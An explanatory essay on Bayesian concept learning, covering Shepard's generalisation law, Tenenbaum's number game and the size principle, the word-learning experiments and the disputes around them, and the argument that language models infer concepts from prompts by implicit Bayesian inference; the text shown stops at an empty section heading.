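# Bayesian generalisation from a few examples as a model of how AI systems extend concepts

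## How a Bayesian learner extends a concept from a few examples

Bayesian concept learning is a theory from cognitive science about how a learner extends a word or rule from a few examples to new cases. A child hears the word "dog" for two or three animals and soon applies it to other dogs, and mostly not to cats. According to the theory, the learner considers the concepts the word might stand for, weighs each by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it accounts for the examples, and uses those weights to judge where else the word applies. Psychologists developed the theory in the 1980s and 1990s to explain human judgement. Large AI models now do something that looks similar when they pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Their developers also shape their behaviour with training examples that cover only a small part of the situations the models will later face. If the theory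 describes these models too, it should help predict how they will handle new cases.

The theory starts from the fact that a few examples fit a huge number of concepts. Suppose a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest, and we know only that it accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64. It might accept all powers of two, all even numbers, all numbers under 80, or all powers of two except 4 and 32. There are 2^96 sets of numbers that contain those four, and exactly half of them also contain 12, so logic alone can't settle whether the program accepts 12. Yet nearly everyone who sees the four numbers expects the program to accept 32 and reject 12.

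This guessing task is the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum used to set out the theory in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999). The same puzzle arises outside arithmetic. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the list Austin, Dallas, Houston. Most people would take it for a list of cities in Texas, although "cities in the United States" fits just as well.

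### Shepard's law: one example

In 1987, the psychologist Roger Shepard studied the simplest case, generalising from a single example. He placed things in a "psychological space", where things that people find alike lie close together, and found that the chance of extending a property from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. He explained this by proposing that the learner assumes the example lies in a "consequential" region, where everything has the property, but does not know the region's location or size. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) restates this explanation.

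Uncertainty about the region can produce an exponential generalisation curve. Suppose the space has one dimension and the region is an interval of length s, with the example equally likely to sit anywhere inside it. A second item at distance d from the example falls inside the same interval with probability 1 − d/s if d is less than s, and 0 otherwise. The learner doesn't know s, so it averages this probability over its beliefs about s. If those beliefs follow the curve (s/μ²)e^(−s/μ), which peaks at s = μ, the average is exactly e^(−d/μ). Other beliefs about s give somewhat different curves, but none gets steeper as the distance grows.

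The law has held up well. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested it on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, using 605,019 human judgements. An exponential curve correlated with the judgements at 0.96 on average, after a correction for noise in the ratings.

Shepard's account handles only one example. It also requires things to be points in a continuous space, which is awkward for a concept like "power of two", because 64 and 65 are close in size but have little else in common. In *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) extended the account to several examples and to concepts of any structure. They kept Shepard's idea of averaging over candidate regions but allowed a region to be any set of things.

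### The parts of the theory

The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, the extension of "power of two" is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. In the theory, a candidate concept, or hypothesis, is just such a set. The usual symbol for a hypothesis is h, and |h| is the number of things in it, so |h| is 7 for the powers of two and 50 for the even numbers.

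The hypothesis space is the set of concepts a learner can consider. The learner cannot infer a concept outside this space, no matter how many examples it sees.

Each hypothesis has a prior, written p(h), which is how plausible it is before the learner sees any example. It also has a likelihood, p(X | h), which is how probable the observed examples X would be if h were the true concept. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, p(h | X), the plausibility of h once the examples are in:

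p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis h′ in the space and only makes the posteriors add up to one. To compare two hypotheses, the learner can ignore it and multiply the ratio of their priors by the ratio of their likelihoods.

Probability theory alone doesn't determine the likelihood, which depends on how the examples were produced, so the theory needs an assumption about that. Under weak sampling, items are chosen independently of the concept and labelled afterwards. For example, someone draws a number from a bag holding the numbers from 1 to 100, without regard to what the program accepts, then feeds it in and reports that the program accepted it. The chance of drawing 16 is 1 in 100 whether the concept is "even" or "power of two". Learning that the program accepts 16 therefore eliminates every hypothesis that doesn't contain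 16, but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others.

Now imagine that someone who knows the concept picks a number from inside it, as a teacher would when choosing an illustration. This is strong sampling. If every member of the concept is equally likely to come up, the chance of seeing 16 is 1/50 under "even" and 1/7 under "power of two". For n examples, each picked independently of the others, the likelihood is

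p(X | h) = 1/|h|^n if h contains all the examples, and 0 otherwise.

The size principle follows from this formula. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones become more probable relative to larger ones, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples. For instance, a program that picked even numbers at random would produce four powers of two in a row only about once in 4,800 attempts, so seeing four of them favours "powers of two" over "even numbers". Psychologists call such an unlikely run a suspicious coincidence. A model of generalisation should reproduce the suspicious coincidence effect, in which a learner generalises more narrowly after several similar examples than after one. According to *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017), the size principle would be a good candidate for a second law of generalisation, alongside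 Shepard's, if it holds widely.

The learner still has to give an answer about a new item y. It doesn't need to pick a favourite hypothesis in order to do so. It adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that contain y:

p(y belongs to the concept | X) = Σ p(h | X), summed over every h that contains y.

Tenenbaum calls this step hypothesis averaging. A hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the probability that each item it covers belongs to the concept, and adds nothing for other items.

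### The number game, worked through

The 33 arithmetical rules that Padmanabhan and colleagues list with their sizes form a hypothesis space small enough to work through on paper. The rules are odd numbers, even numbers, squares, cubes and primes; numbers ending in each of the ten digits; multiples of 3 to 9, of 11 and of 12; and powers of each number from 2 to 10. We assume strong sampling and a uniform prior, so each rule starts with probability 1/33.

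The first example is 16. Seven of the 33 rules contain it.

| Rule | Members | Likelihood | Posterior | Contains 32 | Contains 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.020 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 0.040 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| Multiples of eight | 12 | 0.083 | 0.11 | yes | no |
| Squares | 10 | 0.100 | 0.14 | no | no |
| Numbers ending in six | 10 | 0.100 | 0.14 | no | no |
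| Powers of two | 7 | 0.143 | 0.19 | yes | no |
| Powers of four | 4 | 0.250 | 0.34 | no | no |

The prior is the same for every rule, so it cancels, and each rule's posterior is its likelihood divided by 0.736, the sum of the seven likelihoods. The four rules that contain 32 have likelihoods that add up to 0.286, so the learner gives 32 a probability of 0.286/0.736, or about 0.39. Only the two largest rules contain 12. Their likelihoods add up to 0.060, so the learner gives 12 a probability of 0.060/0.736, or about 0.08.

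The most plausible rule at this stage is "powers of four", which doesn't contain 32. A learner that used only its best guess would reject 32, but averaging also takes the other possible rules into account.

The learner then sees 8, 2 and 64 as well. The number 8 eliminates the squares, the powers of four and the numbers ending in six. The number 2 eliminates the multiples of four and of eight. That leaves the even numbers and the powers of two, and 64 belongs to both. The likelihood ratio is (50/7)^4, which favours the powers of two by about 2,600 to 1. Both rules contain 32, so the probability that it belongs to the concept is now 1. Only the even numbers contain 12, so its probability has dropped to about 0.0004.

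Under weak sampling, the same four numbers don't favour either rule, because the likelihood is the same for every rule that fits them. The even numbers and the powers of two each stay at a probability of one half, so the learner gives 12 a one-half probability of belonging to the concept. The next table shows the probability for 12 at each step of the sequence.

| Examples so far | Rules that still fit | Probability of 12, strong sampling | Probability of 12, weak sampling |
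|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | seven | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 16, 8 | four | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 16, 8, 2 | two | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | two | 0.0004 | 0.50 |

Under weak sampling, the second example makes 12 more probable, because the three rules that 8 eliminates all exclude 12. Later examples leave the probabilities unchanged. The learner could see any number of powers of two above 1 without coming to doubt that the concept was "even numbers", because they are all even. Only a rejected even number, or the number 1 as an example, would rule that concept out.

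Which assumption a learner should make depends on where its examples come from, and in most real situations neither extreme is right. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, illustrate this with a learner who wants to know how strong beer is and tries two bottles of Victoria Bitter, one of Tooheys New and one of Coopers Pale Ale. All four are 4.5 or 4.6 per cent alcohol. Under strong sampling, this would be good evidence that all beer lies between 4 and 5 per cent. But two of the bottles are the same beer, all four are Australian, and bars that stock one often stock the others, so they are weaker evidence about beer in general, which includes the Belgian beer Duvel at 8.5 per cent.

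Their remedy is a mixture. Let θ be the probability that any given example is a genuine draw from the concept, with the example otherwise carrying no information about the concept's size. For numbers from 1 to 100 the likelihood of one example then becomes

p(x | h) = (1 − θ)/100 + θ/|h| if h contains x, and 0 otherwise.

Setting θ to 1 gives strong sampling, and setting it to 0 gives weak sampling. In the number game, after the four examples, a learner with θ at one half still favours the powers of two over the even numbers by about 670 to 1, and one with θ at one tenth favours them by about 20 to 1. A learner can therefore give little weight to strong sampling and still narrow the concept, but it needs more examples to narrow it as far.

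### Graded and all-or-none judgements from one formula

Before this work, psychologists tended to attribute generalisation to two separate mechanisms. One compares a new item with remembered examples and gives a graded answer, and the other applies an abstract rule and answers yes or no. Tenenbaum argued that the same calculation produces both kinds of answer, as the numbers above illustrate.

After the single example 16, the learner's probabilities are 0.86 for 64, 0.75 for 4, 0.39 for 8 and for 32, 0.35 for 36, 0.08 for 12 and 0.03 for 10. These resemble a similarity scale, since 64 shares six of the seven candidate properties with 16 (it is even, a square, a power of two and so on), while 10 shares only evenness, which half of all the numbers have. But the model has no built-in measure of similarity. The probabilities vary gradually because the posterior is spread over many overlapping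 rules, and each number's probability is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the rules that contain it. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, almost all of the posterior probability is on one rule, so every number's probability is close to 0 or 1, and an observer would describe the learner as following a rule.

How fast the posterior sharpens depends on how much smaller the smallest fitting rule is than the next smallest. The examples 60, 80, 10 and 30 fit three rules, which are numbers ending in zero (10 members), multiples of five (20) and even numbers (50). The smallest is half the size of the next, so four examples favour it by only 2^4, or 16 to 1, compared with 2,600 to 1 for the powers of two. Numbers ending in zero get a posterior of about 0.94, and the probability that 55 belongs to the concept is still about 0.06 because it is a multiple of five.

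Sometimes the examples favour the smallest hypothesis only slightly. None of the 33 rules fits 16, 23, 19 and 20, so a learner with only those rules could not generalise from these examples. Tenenbaum's full model also includes hypotheses about magnitude, one for each of the 5,050 intervals of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100, for a total of 5,083 hypotheses. The smallest interval that fits the four examples runs from 16 to 23 and has eight members. The interval from 15 to 23 has nine, so the examples are only (9/8)^4, or about 1.6, times as likely under the smaller interval. Because dozens of intervals are almost equally probable, the probability that a number belongs to the concept falls gradually with its distance from the examples. People's judgements show the same gradient, like the one Shepard described, although the learner has seen as many examples as in the powers-of-two case.

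Tenenbaum shows what averaging and the size principle each contribute by removing them one at a time. A learner that averages over hypotheses without the size principle is a pure similarity model, which counts the hypotheses that the new item shares with all the examples. It gives a graded answer after one example, but it is also the learner that was stuck at one half for 12. A learner that keeps the size principle but doesn't average is a pure rule model, which always adopts the smallest hypothesis that fits. This works well for 16, 8, 2 and 64, but from 16 alone the model would choose "powers of four" and reject 8 and 32 outright. Each model does well when the ingredient it lacks would have made little difference.

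### What the prior contributes

The uniform prior over 33 rules keeps the arithmetic simple, but it hides how much the result depends on the prior. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" has only five members and contains all four examples (16, 8, 2 and 64), so the size principle favours it over the plain powers of two by (7/5)^4, or nearly 4 to 1. The set containing only the four examples is favoured over the plain rule by more than 9 to 1. A learner that used only the likelihood would therefore memorise its examples. A Bayesian learner avoids this because such rules have a very low prior or don't appear in the hypothesis space at all. If "powers of two except 4 and 32" starts with a thousandth of the prior of "powers of two", the plain rule is still favoured by about 260 to 1.

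A learner with no such preferences learns almost nothing. If it gave an equal prior to every possible set of numbers from 1 to 100, then after the same four examples, even with strong sampling, each of the other 96 numbers would have a probability of about 0.48 of belonging to the concept. For example, 32 would be no more likely to belong than 12 or 87.

Among reasonable rules, by contrast, the influence of the prior fades as the learner sees more examples. If "even numbers" has ten times the prior of any other rule on the list, the probability of 12 after 16 alone rises from 0.08 to 0.26, but after all four examples the powers of two are still ahead by 260 to 1. The influence of the hypothesis space doesn't fade in this way. With the 33 rules, 17 has a probability of exactly zero after 16, because no rule on the list contains both. Adding the intervals to the space gives 17 some support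 because it is next to 16.

Bayes' rule doesn't supply the prior or the hypothesis space, so whoever applies the theory has to choose them. Tenenbaum took the general form of his from earlier studies of which digits people find similar. The digits fell into groups with a common arithmetical property, such as 2, 4 and 8, and groups of neighbours, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. He divided half of the prior equally among the arithmetical rules and spread the other half over the intervals, giving the most to those of middling length, using the same curve that yields the exact exponential in Shepard's problem. These choices are sensible, but a critic can fairly say that a good part of the model's success comes from them.

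### Three ways a language model meets examples

A large language model interprets new examples using what it learned in earlier training, not a hypothesis space that someone wrote down. Examples can reach the model in three ways.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. The training algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

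Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually ones that people have chosen or written to produce a particular behaviour, and it also changes the weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The model adapts to examples in the prompt while it produces its answer, and this adaptation does not carry over to the next conversation. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that a few examples in a prompt are often enough, whereas good generalisation from fine-tuning often takes hundreds or thousands.

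Learning from a prompt and learning through fine-tuning differ in more than quantity. Lampinen and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material both ways. One set of sentences described fictional celebrities, with the name before the description, such as a certain person directed a certain film. The researchers then gave the model the description and asked for the name. With all the sentences in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After ordinary fine-tuning on them, its accuracy was near zero because it tended to give names it had seen in the answer position during training, whatever the question.

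Prompting doesn't always produce better generalisation than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages, where the model has to learn the grammar from sample strings. For most models, fine-tuning worked better on new strings from the same language. Learning a grammar from many samples is a different task from reversing a known fact, so the two results don't contradict each other. But together they make it unlikely that a single prior and a single hypothesis space will describe a model under both methods.

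Of the three, the prompt looks most like the number game. It supplies a few examples and a new case to judge, and the model's weights hold background knowledge that could serve as the prior. Fine-tuning and pretraining are less similar, because they adjust billions of weights in small steps without listing candidate concepts. The theory could still apply to them, just as it can apply to people who don't consciously compute (50/7)^4, because Tenenbaum offered it as an account of which conclusions a learner should reach and left open how the learner would reach them.

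The theory can be tested only against a language model's behaviour. Suppose the people who chose the examples had one concept in mind, the intended concept. The inferred concept is the one that best fits the model's answers on new cases. One test is whether the inferred concept narrows as similar examples accumulate, at roughly the rate the size principle predicts. Another is whether it matters if the examples were drawn from inside the concept or just happened to fall there.

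## What the theory explains in people, and where it is disputed

Psychologists tested people in this way long before anyone tested language models, and their best-known experiment is about learning a new word. If someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If they point at three Dalmatians and call each one a fep, the size principle favours the narrowest meaning. The theory therefore predicts that people will apply the word to other breeds less readily after three examples than after one.

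### One Dalmatian and three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this prediction on 22 students in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007). The students helped a puppet that spoke a foreign language find the objects it wanted. On each trial they saw one or three pictures with a new word, then chose everything else the word applied to from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The three examples could be Dalmatians, dogs of different breeds or different kinds of animal, with matching sets for vegetables and vehicles.

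The researchers also tested three- and four-year-olds with toys. In their last experiment, 36 children each answered yes-or-no questions about ten objects. Children who saw only one example heard its name three times, so they heard the word as often as children who saw three examples.

The table shows how often people extended the word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles. Its labels describe only the animal sets.

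| Examples | Adults: other breeds of dog | Adults: other animals | Children: other breeds of dog | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

When adults saw one Dalmatian labelled with a new word, they extended the word to other breeds 76 per cent of the time. When they saw three Dalmatians, this fell to 16 per cent. Children extended the word less than adults did from a single example, but they also narrowed its meaning when they saw more Dalmatians, and how often they heard the word can't explain this narrowing.

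This result is hard to explain with simpler theories of learning. Suppose a learner just strengthens the link between a word and whatever features are present when it hears the word. Every Dalmatian is also a dog, so three Dalmatians strengthen the link to "dog" as much as the link to "Dalmatian", and the learner has no reason to narrow the word's meaning. Some theories predict the opposite result. *Is Generalization General?* explains that a learner that stores examples and adds up a new item's similarity to them should generalise more broadly as it sees more examples.

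To build a hypothesis space for comparing the Bayesian model with the data in detail, Xu and Tenenbaum had the adults rate how similar pairs of pictures were. They used the ratings to build a tree of nested clusters, such as Dalmatians within dogs within animals. Each cluster became a hypothesis, except for two that were too narrow to be plausible word meanings. They used the average dissimilarity within a cluster as a proxy for its size, because the members of a category like dogs can't all be counted. The prior was higher for clusters that were more distinct from their neighbours.

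The model's predictions correlated with the adults' choices at 0.89, but the model extended the word to other breeds less often than people did. Xu and Tenenbaum then multiplied the prior of the everyday categories "dog", "truck" and "pepper" by ten, a number they chose to fit the data, and the correlation rose to 0.99. With the same change, the correlation with the children's choices fell from 0.91 to 0.89.

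### Does the order or timing of the examples matter?

The students saw their three Dalmatians side by side. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suspected that this arrangement caused the effect by inviting people to compare fine details, such as the pattern of spots. Learners outside a laboratory usually meet examples at different times and places, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 58 adults and varied how they presented the examples.

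With the pictures side by side, people extended the word to 48 per cent of the items at the level of other breeds after one example and to 11 per cent after three. When the three pictures appeared one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, and people extended the word to 31 per cent of these items after one example and 53 per cent after three. Spencer and colleagues then showed six examples in succession. The size principle predicts a much narrower generalisation from six examples than from three, but people extended the word to 52 per cent of these items after six. The figure after one example was 40 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

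Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the experiments also differed in the order of the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw the single examples first, whereas people in the one-at-a-time experiments saw the sets of three or six first. Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each, varying the timing, the order and two other details. They measured the effect as the difference between the one-example and three-example conditions, in standard deviations. When the single examples came first, the effect was large, between 1.10 and 1.43, even when the three pictures appeared one at a time. When the sets of three came first, it was between −0.43 and 0.02.

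Spencer and colleagues had checked the order themselves, in two supplementary experiments with the pictures side by side and the sets of three first, and concluded that it didn't matter. But the gaps between the conditions in those experiments were only 8 and 4 percentage points, compared with 38 in their main side-by-side experiment, which fits Lewis and Frank's conclusion better than their own.

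Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has recently seen three Dalmatians treats the next one as a fourth example, and so gives a narrow answer in both conditions. This is plausible, but the result was much the same when the single Dalmatian came with a different word, even though people usually expect different words to mean different things. The explanation also doesn't fully account for the reversal, which they also found when the sets of three came first and the pictures appeared one at a time. They offer only a tentative guess about what causes the reversal.

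A simple way to avoid the problem is to give different people different conditions. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, did this with 511 people. They found the suspicious coincidence effect whether the examples were shown one at a time or all at once, and also when the three examples were identical. The effect in people therefore seems real, though an experimenter can remove it by changing what people see beforehand.

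The effect alone doesn't prove that people weigh hypotheses. Grant, Nematzadeh and Stevenson (2016), in *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization*, built a model that tracks how strongly a word is associated with features such as "Dalmatian" and "dog". In the model, memory fades faster for fine details than for general ones, and new pairings get the most attention. The word's meaning narrows after three examples presented together and broadens after three presented in sequence, even though the model doesn't use the size principle. But this reversal depends only on timing, so the model would also predict a reversal in the experiments where Lewis and Frank showed the single examples first and found a large effect in the usual direction.

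### Similarity or hypotheses

In the most recent test, *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, Vera (2026) reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data to measure how much of people's behaviour can be explained by similarity. The data contain choices from 520 people, some of whom took part more than once. Vera measured similarity with eight trained image encoders, which are neural networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. The distance between two lists serves as a measure of how different the pictures look. For each choice, Vera calculated how far the test picture was from the average of the examples.

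Distance from the examples partly predicted how people extended the word. People were less likely to extend it to pictures that were further away, whichever of the eight encoders was used to measure distance. The same was true with a network with random weights, so the result doesn't depend entirely on what the encoders had learned.

But distance did not explain why people's answers depended on which examples they saw. Some test pictures, such as a turtle or a horse, shared only the broadest category with a Dalmatian. People extended the word to 1.1 per cent of such pictures after three examples of one narrow kind, and to 77.5 per cent after three examples from across the broad category. In the encoder that Vera studied most closely, the average distance from the examples was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.89 and 0.85.

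If people extended a word according to distance alone, they would extend it at nearly equal rates whenever the distances from the examples were nearly equal. A learner with hypotheses behaves differently, because examples can rule out concepts even when they hardly change the distances. For instance, a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig rule out "Dalmatian" and "dog". The smallest natural concept left is "animal", which includes a turtle even if it looks little like the average of the three.

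This contrast supports the idea that people use hypotheses, but it provides little evidence about the size principle, because a toucan rules out "dog" under both weak and strong sampling. The evidence for the size principle is that people generalise less to other breeds after three Dalmatians, even though these examples are consistent with both "dog" and "animal".

The case against similarity is also unsettled. Vera made this comparison after seeing the adults' results, and it rests on 12 test pictures. Vera also asked how well a learner could do if it accepted every picture within a fixed distance of the average example. Going from narrow to broad examples raised the adults' acceptance rate by 76 percentage points. For the fixed-distance learner, the rise was 67 points with the best encoder and only 8 with the worst, but one more picture out of the 12 would have brought the best almost level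 with people. A similarity learner can also become more tolerant when its examples are more varied. Vera tried one such rule, which accepts a picture if it fits the examples at least as well as the least typical of them does. With this rule, all eight encoders accepted none of the 12 pictures after narrow examples and between 5 and 11 after broad ones. Seven of them also accepted some pictures from the wrong broad category, which people almost never did. The eighth accepted 10 of the 12 and made no such mistakes.

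The two accounts also overlap. Xu and Tenenbaum built their hypotheses from similarity ratings, so their model depends on some notion of similarity. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, argues that Bayesian explanations complement similarity-based ones rather than replace them.

### Do people consider how the examples were chosen?

The size principle applies only if the examples come from inside the concept, so people should generalise differently when they know the examples were chosen in another way. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in a separate 2007 study, described by Spencer and colleagues, in which some learners chose the additional examples themselves. A learner who picks two more Dalmatians and finds out they are feps has learned nothing about whether poodles are feps, because they never asked about a poodle. As predicted, these learners extended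 the word more broadly than learners whose examples came from a knowledgeable teacher. Spencer and colleagues concede that memory and attention don't readily explain this result.

Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, found a similar sensitivity to how examples are chosen at about 15 months of age. Infants watched an experimenter draw blue balls, which squeaked, from a box of blue and yellow balls. They were less likely to try to make a yellow ball squeak when most of the balls in the box were yellow than when most were blue. Drawing only blue balls from a mostly yellow box would be a suspicious coincidence unless the experimenter was picking out the balls that squeak.

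Adults do less well when they have to judge written arguments. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, asked 41 students to compare two arguments that raccoons have some biological property. One cited a single animal, such as the lion, and the other cited three similar animals, such as the lion, the house cat and the tiger. Under strong sampling, the three cats suggest that only cats have the property, so the argument from one animal should be stronger.

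One group read that the facts came from random pages in a book section listing only animals with the property, which is strong sampling. They preferred the argument from three animals 43 per cent of the time and the argument from one animal 30 per cent of the time. A second group read that someone had picked the animals and then checked them for the property, which is weak sampling, and preferred three animals 73 per cent of the time. With no information about sampling, people preferred three animals 66 per cent of the time, close to the result under weak sampling. The description of the sampling moved people's judgements in the predicted direction, but most judgements did not follow the size principle, even in the strong-sampling group.

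Peterson and Griffiths also looked for the size principle in people's ratings of how similar two things are. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, they treated each feature that two things can share, such as "has wings", as a hypothesis, and estimated how much it adds to the ratings. The size principle predicts that a feature carries less weight the more things have it. This was true in nearly all of 32 sets of words and in all five sets of photographs, with average correlations between about −0.4 and −0.6. The weight fell much more steeply in some sets than in others, and they could not explain why.

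These results support strong sampling less than they seem to. Peterson and Griffiths cite earlier work by Navarro and Perfors, who showed that the same pattern can arise without any sampling assumption if people prefer features that group similar things together.

### Can the theory fit anything?

Critics object that Bayesian modellers could fit almost any behaviour, because they can choose the prior, the hypothesis space and the sampling assumption. Jones and Love made a version of this argument in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), complaining that many such models are built with little attention to psychological mechanisms or to measurements of the environment people learn from. Bowers and Davis (2012) compared the models to just-so stories, arguing that modellers often adjust their assumptions after seeing the data. Marcus and Davis (2013) added that researchers tend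 to report the tasks on which the models do well, and change the assumptions from one task to the next.

The experiments above give the critics some support. Xu and Tenenbaum chose the factor of ten to fit their data. They also told participants to rate similarity by whatever had mattered to them when deciding what the word applied to, so the hypothesis space wasn't fully independent of the behaviour it was meant to explain. Lewis and Frank explained the effect of order only after they had found it. Fernbach notes that the theory makes no prediction when people aren't told how the examples were chosen, because it can accommodate either assumption.

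In reply, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) argued that Bayesian inference is a framework for stating theories, and that experiments test the particular models people build with it. The framework can be flexible even if each model makes predictions that experiments could prove wrong.

Whatever the prior, the word-learning model predicts that people will generalise a word more narrowly after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one. Suppose a learner considers only two meanings, "Dalmatian" and "dog", and there are r times as many dogs as Dalmatians. By the size principle, each further Dalmatian multiplies the odds in favour of "Dalmatian" by r, so going from one example to three multiplies them by r². A modeller can adjust the prior to match how broadly people generalise from one example, but can't use it to remove the predicted narrowing.

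The size of the concepts is less constrained. If we treat the adults' 76 and 16 per cent as probabilities that the word means "dog", the odds in favour of "Dalmatian" rose by a factor of about 17, which makes r about 4. The children's figures give about 3. Dalmatians are far fewer than a quarter of all dogs, so people narrowed the word much less than the model predicts if size means the number of dogs. Perhaps people judge size by how varied a category is, as Xu and Tenenbaum assumed, or only partly trust that the examples are random draws from the concept. Either assumption can fit these numbers, so the critics are right that the model is flexible here.

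The model predicts that people who know more about a category will generalise more narrowly from several examples of one kind, but Jenkins et al. (2015) found that children with more knowledge generalised more broadly than both less knowledgeable children and adults. The model could not reproduce this result even when its inputs reflected children's own similarity judgements. Jenkins et al. suggest that adding children's knowledge of how words are formed to the model might explain the result, but that addition would need testing on new data.

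## The case that language models infer concepts from a prompt as Bayesian learners do

The way language models are trained gives supporters of the Bayesian theory an argument that they lack for people. In pretraining, a model has to continue texts that differ in subject, style and purpose, and to do this well it must infer what kind of document each one is. On this view, the model uses the same ability when a prompt contains examples. Pretraining has given it a prior over the concepts that texts tend to follow, the examples are its evidence, and it answers by hypothesis averaging.

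Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Their example is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gives the highest probability to "Polish". OpenAI had not trained it to learn from lists of examples. But its training data included many biographies, in which a nationality often follows a name, and the two examples are enough to suggest that pattern.

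### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Pretraining scores a model by its log loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits.

Suppose each training sequence arises in two steps. Chance first picks a concept h, with probability p(h), and the concept then generates the sequence item by item. The model sees the items so far, X, but not the concept, and has to predict the next item, y. The true probability of y is

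p(y | X) = Σ p(y | X, h) p(h | X), summed over every concept h.

This is hypothesis averaging again, applied to the next item in a sequence. Now let q(y | X) be the probability that the model gives to y. Its expected loss after seeing X is

−Σ p(y | X) log q(y | X) = −Σ p(y | X) log p(y | X) + Σ p(y | X) log [p(y | X) / q(y | X)],

where the sums run over every possible next item. The right-hand side is the left-hand side with the same quantity added and subtracted. Its first term is the entropy of the next item, which is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew p exactly. The model can't change that. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, and it is the model's excess loss.

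The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p agree on every item. This follows because the natural logarithm of any positive number z is at most z − 1, and equals it only when z is 1. If we replace z with q/p and average over p, we find that minus the divergence is at most Σq − Σp, which is zero because each set of probabilities adds up to one. The result holds after every X that can occur, so the posterior-weighted average has a lower expected loss than any other predictor.

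*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) applies this argument to transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. It shows that a network's training loss and its average divergence from the Bayesian answer differ only by a constant, so lowering one lowers the other.

In the number game, suppose half of the training sequences are random draws from the even numbers up to 100, and half are random draws from the powers of two in the same range. After the single number 16, the posterior is 0.88 for the powers of two and 0.12 for the even numbers, so the chance that the next number is not a power of two is about 0.11. A network that puts nearly all its weight on the likelier rule, and gives this outcome a probability of 0.01, has an average loss 0.24 bits higher than a network that gives it 0.11. For a network that gives it 0.5, the average loss is 0.51 bits higher.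 Training therefore pushes both networks towards 0.11, even though Bayes' rule was never programmed into them.

The training data also determine which sampling assumption the best predictor makes. In this example the numbers are drawn from inside the concept, so the best predictor follows the size principle. If the training sequences were random numbers labelled as inside or outside the concept, it would assume weak sampling instead. Text contains both kinds of sequence, so we can't tell from this argument alone how strongly a language model should narrow a concept.

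### What the result requires

The result describes the best possible predictor, and a real network may fall short of it. To match it, the network needs the capacity to represent the weighted average, enough training to find it, and prompts that resemble its training sequences. A sequence that never occurs in training adds nothing to the training loss, so training doesn't directly shape the network's predictions for it. The network can also get rare sequences wrong with little increase in the loss.

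*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) separates the sources of a trained network's error by comparing the network with a predictor that already knows the concept. Part of the network's excess loss comes from its distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor. Another part is unavoidable, because the ideal predictor doesn't know the concept either. The remaining parts appear only when the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

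A sceptic can also object that the result shows only that the best predictor reproduces the probabilities in its training data. There are many ways to write those probabilities as an average over concepts, and the most trivial treats every possible document as its own concept. Calling a model Bayesian therefore doesn't predict its behaviour until someone specifies which concepts it weighs, and nobody has a list of those concepts for ordinary text.

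### From training text to prompts

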